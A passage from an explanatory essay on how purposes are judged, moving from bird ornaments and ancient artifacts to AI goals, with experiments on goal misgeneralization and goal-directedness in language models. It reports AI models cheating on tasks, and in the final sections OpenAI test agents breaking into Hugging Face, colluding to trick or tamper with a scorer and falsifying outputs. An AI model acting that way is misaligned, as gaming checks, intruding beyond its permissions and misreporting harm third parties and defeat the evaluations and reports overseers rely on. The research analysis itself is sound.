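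In 2010, Richard Prum argued that this model, which Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick had worked out in the early 1980s, should be the null model for ornaments. He thought biologists should assume that an ornament is arbitrary until they have evidence that it carries information, just as a stretch of DNA can be assumed to be junk until there is evidence that it has a function.

Several experiments bear on the dispute:

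- In 1982, Malte Andersson cut and glued the tails of widowbirds in Kenya. Males with lengthened tails attracted more nesting females. This shows that females prefer long tails, but both accounts predict that.
- Geoffrey Hill reported in 1991 that female house finches prefer redder males, which also bring more food to the nest. The red pigment comes from the diet. This favors information.
- Marion Petrie found in 1994 that the chicks of peacocks with larger eyespots grew and survived better, even though she had assigned the mates at random. But a seven-year study in Japan, which Mariko Takahashi and colleagues published in 2008, found no sign that peahens preferred the more elaborate trains.
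- Alexandra Basolo attached plastic "swords" to the tails of male platyfish in 1990. Females preferred them, although males of their species have no sword. A taste that existed before the ornament can't have evolved in order to read it.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Zofia Prokop and colleagues found that attractive fathers tend to have attractive sons, but found little evidence that their offspring are healthier or live longer. Prum's view predicts this pattern. But Andrew Pomiankowski showed in 1987 that the line of balance points disappears if choosing puts the female at any disadvantage, such as lost time or exposure to predators. Selection then erodes the preference unless something else maintains it. Random mutation might do so if it tends to make ornaments smaller, because choosing would then still bring a benefit. The strength of Pomiankowski's objection therefore depends largely on how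 great the disadvantage is in the wild, which is hard to measure. With any null model, there is also a risk that a small study will fail to reject it and people will treat that failure as proof that the ornament means nothing.

Even if Prum is right about the peacock, the train has a purpose. It spread because it attracted mates, so on the selected-effects theory, attracting mates is its function. By Dunnell's definition it wouldn't be stylistic, since it affects reproductive success. The arbitrary part is that peahens like eyespots and not something else.

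### Judging an unknown feature

The by-product explanation is the one to try first, because it is the easiest to overlook once a feature has caught someone's attention. Would the feature be there anyway, given the material, the method of manufacture, ordinary use and whatever else the makers clearly wanted? If so, only signs of extra attention to the feature itself count toward a purpose. After that, the observer can look for the evidence that each category predicts:

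| Category | Observations in its favor | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Practical use | Wear or residues where the task would leave them; shape that varies with the task; a replica that works better than something simpler | A later owner may have used the object for something else |
| Display | Extra work where others would see it; differences that follow rank or group; stronger responses from those who see it | People can recognize a group by habits that nobody meant as signals |
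| Ceremonial use | The same formal treatment again and again, at particular places or times; usable things broken or buried on purpose; inscriptions or images of rites | People also bury things to hide them, and failure to find a practical use isn't evidence |
| By-product | The feature appears wherever its cause does, even where nobody could see or use it | Someone may later have found a use for it |

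More than one verdict can apply to the same system, and each should be about a particular feature. Stonehenge's solar axis was deliberate and probably ceremonial, while its lunar rectangle may be a by-product. The evidence for the axis doesn't show what the builders hoped to achieve by aligning the monument with the solstice.

"Undetermined" is the right verdict when the remaining explanations predict the same observations, or when the evidence that would have distinguished them has decayed. It doesn't mean that the object was ceremonial or that it had no purpose. The dodecahedra are undetermined for now. A candle stand, a cult object and a metalworker's showpiece could all be unworn, undocumented and buried in a pit, so another unworn dodecahedron from another field would do little to show which explanation is right. Wax inside many of them, the same pattern of rubbing around the holes,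 or one picture of somebody holding one would be much stronger evidence.

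## Attributing purposes and goals to AI systems

People disagree about what AI models are trying to do, and about whether they are trying to do anything. These questions ought to be easier to settle than what a Roman dodecahedron was for, because most of the models' developers can still be asked, the developers have records of the training, and anyone with a copy of a model can run it again under new conditions. People still disagree partly because a question about a model's purpose can mean four different things.

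### Four questions about one model

A company might want a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their bills. The company may have trained it by rewarding answers that human raters liked. A customer may use the chatbot to practice Spanish. The chatbot may steer conversations toward something else, such as getting the customer to agree with it.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely when it has led to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. To separate the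 coin from the end of the level, the researchers then put it in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

The agent still dodged enemies competently, so it hadn't just stopped working. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in new conditions keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

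| Question | Where to look for the answer | Answer for the coin agent |
|---|---|---|
| What did its developers want it for? | Plans, documents, testimony | Showing that an agent can learn the wrong goal |
| What did training reward? | Training code and logs | Reaching the coin |
| What do people use it for? | Records of use, users' accounts | An example in later research |
| What does it steer toward? | Runs under changed conditions | The right-hand end of the level |

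The agent did exactly what its developers wanted when it ran past the coin, because they had built it as a demonstration.

A success rate can easily hide this sort of failure. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%, since a player often runs into it on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it wanted the coin.

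Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced this divergence by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level.

A recent language model shows a milder divergence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, text descriptions of small mazes and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward it.

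Arghal and colleagues also built a maze with two equally short routes, one of which had a key on it that was useless for the task. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A model unaffected by the key would be expected to pick it up about half the time, unless it favored that side for some other reason. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

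What a model steers toward can also differ from what its users want. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that models sometimes cheated on its tasks even though they were aware that users didn't want this. The evidence for this awareness was the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Whether a trained network has selected effects, as a heart does, depends on how training works.

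A neural network contains a large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. The usual method is *gradient descent*. A program runs the network on some examples, measures its error L, and works out how L would change if each weight w were slightly larger. It then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has only one weight, outputs w, and should output 1, so that its error is (1 − w)². If it starts at w = 0 with η = 0.1, the weight goes to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488, and so on toward 1.

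On most accounts, selection requires alternatives that actually existed. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single network, with no rival networks that do worse and disappear. This is the main reason to deny that it gives a network selected effects.

One reply is that the derivative ∂L/∂w is a comparison with slightly different networks. A programmer could get much the same result by making two copies of the one-weight network, one with the weight a little higher and one with it a little lower, and keeping whichever did better. This is selection among copies, like Wolfram's searches by random mutation. It would be odd if the weight had a function when the programmer used copies but not when the programmer used the derivative. However, people who accept the historical theory already accept similarly odd results, such as that Swampman's heart has no function.

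Another reply looks inside the network. Developers often add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w.

If the learning rate times the weight-decay coefficient (ηλ) is 0.0001, a weight that doesn't affect the error loses about 63% of its size in 10,000 steps and more than 99% in 50,000. Other weights stay large because of their effect on the error, which resembles Garson's claim about connections between nerve cells. But decay shrinks each weight separately, and Garson now requires that members of a population affect one another through shared resources. The weights may still compete, because once some have removed an error, training no longer adjusts the others to remove it. Calling the remaining error a resource seems a stretch, but no more so than some other cases in that debate.

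Some stages of a language model's development also involve alternatives that actually exist. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This is similar to how the rat tries various movements and keeps pulling the lever. Developers also save many versions of a model, test them, and release copies of the one they like best. So even someone who thinks that gradient descent selects nothing can accept that a released model has some selected effects, such as scoring well on its developers' tests.

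Some philosophers have used a language model's training history to explain what its internal states are about. On historical theories of content, what a state represents depends on which of its effects led selection or learning to favor states of that kind. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models can have states with the right kind of history to represent the world. In their view, training on people's preferences can give a model's states functions that involve the world, for example if raters reward factual accuracy, and learning to predict text may also do this in limited domains.

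Li and colleagues found in 2023 that a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello had developed an internal record of the board, and that its predictions depended on this record. A skeptic can say that training favored the record only because it helped predict the symbol for the next move, and that no board was ever involved. The frog example raises the same problem. The record was useful because it matched the positions of the pieces, but the training error depended only on the symbols.

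If training does select, the coin agent's selected effect is reaching the coin, because the reward came from the coin and not from the right-hand end. In Sober's terms, training selected agents that go right but selected them *for* reaching the coin. By this standard, the agent malfunctions when it runs past a coin, but its goal is still to go right. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison with people, who were selected for reproduction but mostly care more about things like food and love than about how many descendants they have. The history of selection is therefore a better guide to what training rewarded than to what the model will pursue in new conditions.

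### Can a machine have goals of its own?

In the 2016 interview, Wolfram argued that because purpose comes from history, a box on a desk could think as well as any brain and still lack the goals that people have. In his view, people provide the goals and machines carry them out. He added that achieving a goal can be automated, but there is no real path to automating the invention of one.

The coin agent is a problem for this view, because people gave it the goal of reaching the coin and it moved to the right instead. Wolfram could reply that moving to the right is only a rule the machine follows, not a goal in the full sense. But a trained network has a history too, and a language model's history includes a large share of what people have written. His premise may therefore support the opposite of his conclusion, at least for systems that learn. He was speaking years before current language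 models existed, and his examples were programs such as WolframAlpha.

*Interpretationists* follow Dennett in looking for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of a system's behavior. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this approach to a chatbot in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). An argument of this kind might compare the claim that a chatbot wants to help with the claim that it only aims to produce the most likely next word. The two claims predict the same answer to many questions, but they differ when a question rests on a popular mistake. If most people who write about the subject repeat the mistake, the most likely text repeats it too, while a helpful answer corrects it.

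A chatbot that reliably corrects such mistakes is easier to interpret as trying to help. Interpretationists still have to say what makes one interpretation better than another because, as McGregor and colleagues showed, every behavior fits some goal.

Patrick Butlin puts more weight on how a system learned. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), he argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks those that also use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. The case for minimal agency is good for the coin agent but weaker for a network that has learned only to predict text, because that network's outputs during training had no consequences for it to learn from. Developers now commonly train language models with both text prediction and reinforcement learning, so an argument that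 text predictors have no goals doesn't settle whether the models people use have any.

A related requirement is that the system contain some representation of its goal, as a dog presumably does when it digs for a bone that isn't there. Experiments can help determine whether a model meets this requirement.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. They use the game of twenty questions to explain why. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, and then asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits its answers. If the person reruns the last step, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it never had one particular object in mind. Similarly, a conversation may be compatible with many characters,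 who want different things.

On this view, it may be a mistake to ask what the model wants, because goals belong to the characters and another prompt can bring out another character. Shanahan and his colleagues think these goals can still cause harm, since a chatbot that plays someone desperate to survive could do real damage if it could send emails or spend money. The character's stability matters most to anyone who has to predict the system. If the same goal appeared under every prompt, there would be little reason to attribute it to a character rather than to the model.

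### Measuring goals in language models

A model that does a task badly may lack either the ability or the commitment. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀).

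Here R is the model's average score, R₀ is what random choices would score, and R* is what the model would score if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. If random stacking averages 14 centimeters, full use of the model's abilities would give 18, and the model reaches 17, then its goal-directedness is 3/4.

To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each necessary ability separately. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimeters tall, and a model could measure each one any number of times, with a typical error of 10% of the height. One reading of a 10-centimeter block is typically off by about 1 centimeter, and the average of four readings by about half that. All eight models measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got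 10.17 centimeters for one and 10.29 for another, a difference far too small to trust. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead and built a tower that wasn't the best available.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

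Newer models have replaced all eight, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The method is also limited, whatever the model, because it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be faithfully pursuing that goal. A low score could therefore mean either that a model has no goal or that it has a different one.

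In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences that nobody had put in the prompt. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fit a utility function, which assigns each outcome a value. No such function fits if a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since 2 of the 8 possible patterns are cycles. They report that more capable models make more coherent choices, and they conclude that value systems emerge in the models.

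Coherence alone is weak evidence of a goal. If a program always picks whichever outcome comes first in the alphabet, its choices never form a cycle and a utility function fits them perfectly, but the program isn't trying to bring those outcomes about. A model's answers may also depend on how the questions are asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell surveyed language models about cultural values and found that the results were unstable when the format of the questions changed. A question that allows only two answers can also produce a preference where the model would otherwise have expressed none.

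If a model's coherent answers reflect a goal, the model should also act on the preferences it states. Instead of asking about preferences, an experimenter could give the model a task in which it can bring about one of the outcomes by accepting a lower score. A model that ranked an outcome highly in the survey but did nothing to bring it about would not have that outcome as a goal, though it might have an opinion about it.

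Before adding keys to their mazes, Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on grids from 7 to 15 squares wide. It made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes. Rotating a maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just moving in one direction by default, as the coin agent did.

They then trained small networks, called *probes*, to read the layout of the maze from the model's internal activity. The better probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly from the activity just before the model began to reason. It tended to blur the walls, but its best guesses for the goal and the model's position were less than two squares off on average, even in the largest mazes.

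The probes also allow a fairer test of the model's choices, which judges each move against the model's apparent map of the maze. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, about 58% on average would have been right if the maze had matched the probe's output. Some of the mistakes may therefore come from a bad map and not from a weak goal. A control would help here too, because one or two of the four directions usually count as right on any map, so some random moves would also pass.

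Another set of probes was used to predict the model's upcoming moves from its internal activity. With activity from after the model had reasoned, the best probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to predict. With activity from before the reasoning, the same kind of probe got the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, which is still well above the roughly 0.1% expected from guessing.

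Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, just as a wall thermometer can show a room's temperature without being connected to the heater. To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activity with activity from a version of the maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing one layer at a time at the places where the probes had worked had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at certain other places. They regard the causal link as unproven. So far, the evidence from inside the model better supports the claim that it has some information about its goal than the claim that this information guides it.

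### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had not told them to do this, so people wanted to know why they did.

According to an early account reported by the technology news site The Decoder, the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to a passage quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), adds in a summary with the same title as the report that the agents wanted this knowledge to trick the scorer or tamper with it.

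Both accounts can be partly true. About 700 agents joined the attack, and METR's claim is about the most common reason among them. Some agents said they joined to find solutions, and others sought shared equipment or passwords.

The investigators relied on the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out while it works, in about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. This reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation because the agents wrote down their reasons before acting and weren't answering an investigator's question. It also includes a belief that explains their motive. The agents had cheated to get their answers, and they had wrongly concluded from a research paper about the test that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious.

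Some agents' conduct also suggests that they were working for the group. They ended their own attempts so that the others could learn how the scorer responded, which an agent that cared only about passing its own task would have had no reason to do. Several of them described what they were doing as working for the group.

There are also good reasons for doubt:

- The investigators had a total of six days at OpenAI and couldn't read everything, so they used AI models for much of the analysis. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but was "not confident we would have detected it", as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports.
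- Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said that the agents' reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. That is a particular problem here, because a credulous reader will take a stated reason for the real one.
- More than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had falsified. Greenblatt says that the cases the investigators saw were tests and easy to notice, but harder ones would by their nature be harder to see.
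- The investigation covered little more than a week in July. METR (2026) took no payment, but OpenAI set the limits, and related behavior during training was outside them. The report therefore says more about what the agents wanted than about how they came to want it.

An agent, like a person, can also sincerely give a reason that isn't what drove its behavior. The best check would be to change the circumstances. In a sealed copy of the test, researchers could truthfully tell some agents that the scorer doesn't look at how they got their answers. If METR is right, those agents should investigate the scorer much less. If they investigated it just as much, that would be evidence that the stated motive wasn't the real one.

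Another of Greenblatt's claims about motive depends on the difference between a goal and a by-product. The agents tried to alter records of what they had done, but he says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. On his reading, they were trying to fool the scorer, and misleading a human reader would have been a side effect. The distinction is little comfort to someone who later has to rely on those records, but it affects the remedy. A developer might stop agents from trying to fool the scorer by correcting what they believe about it, while agents that wanted to deceive people would presumably find another way to do so.

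### What a claim about a goal has to specify

The claim "This system has goal G" can sound precise but omit most of the details needed to test it. The first detail to specify is which system the claim is about. For a chatbot, this might be the network, the network with a particular prompt, or the character it is playing. In OpenAI's case, it might be one agent or the whole group.

Even within the coin agent, two parts learned different things. The *actor*, which chose the moves, learned to go right. The *critic*, which estimated how much reward to expect and helped to train the actor, learned to value the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from the game. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Other tests suggested that it valued being right against the end wall, so the researchers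 made the wall passable to see whether the agent would stay beside it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it.

That experiment also shows why anyone who attributes a goal to a system should say which rival goals they are ruling out. In ordinary levels, the agent's behavior looks the same whether its goal is to go right, reach the wall or reach the coin, and "the agent is trying to finish the level" could describe all three.

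| What to specify | The coin agent | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The actor, not the critic | Many of the agents that joined the attack, not necessarily each one |
| The goal, and what it excludes | Going right, not reaching the coin or the wall | Learning how the scorer works, not stealing solutions |
| The conditions | CoinRun levels, after training with the coin always at the right | A hard test in July 2026, with a false belief about the scorer |
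| What would count against it | Stopping at the coin or the wall | Undiminished interest in the scorer after learning the truth about it |

The conditions matter because a system can have a stable goal in one range of situations and lose it outside that range. They should include what the system can do and what it treats as true, because otherwise a failure to reach G will look like evidence that it wasn't trying. The claim should also include how often a system without the goal would have done the same thing. For example, Armstrong's agent collected 59% of the coins, but this meant very little because the baseline agent collected 55.5%.

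Someone who says that a chatbot wants to please its users could specify the model and its instructions, then predict that it will praise a bad poem when the user claims to have written it but not when the user claims to have found it. If it praises both, it may just overrate poems in general.
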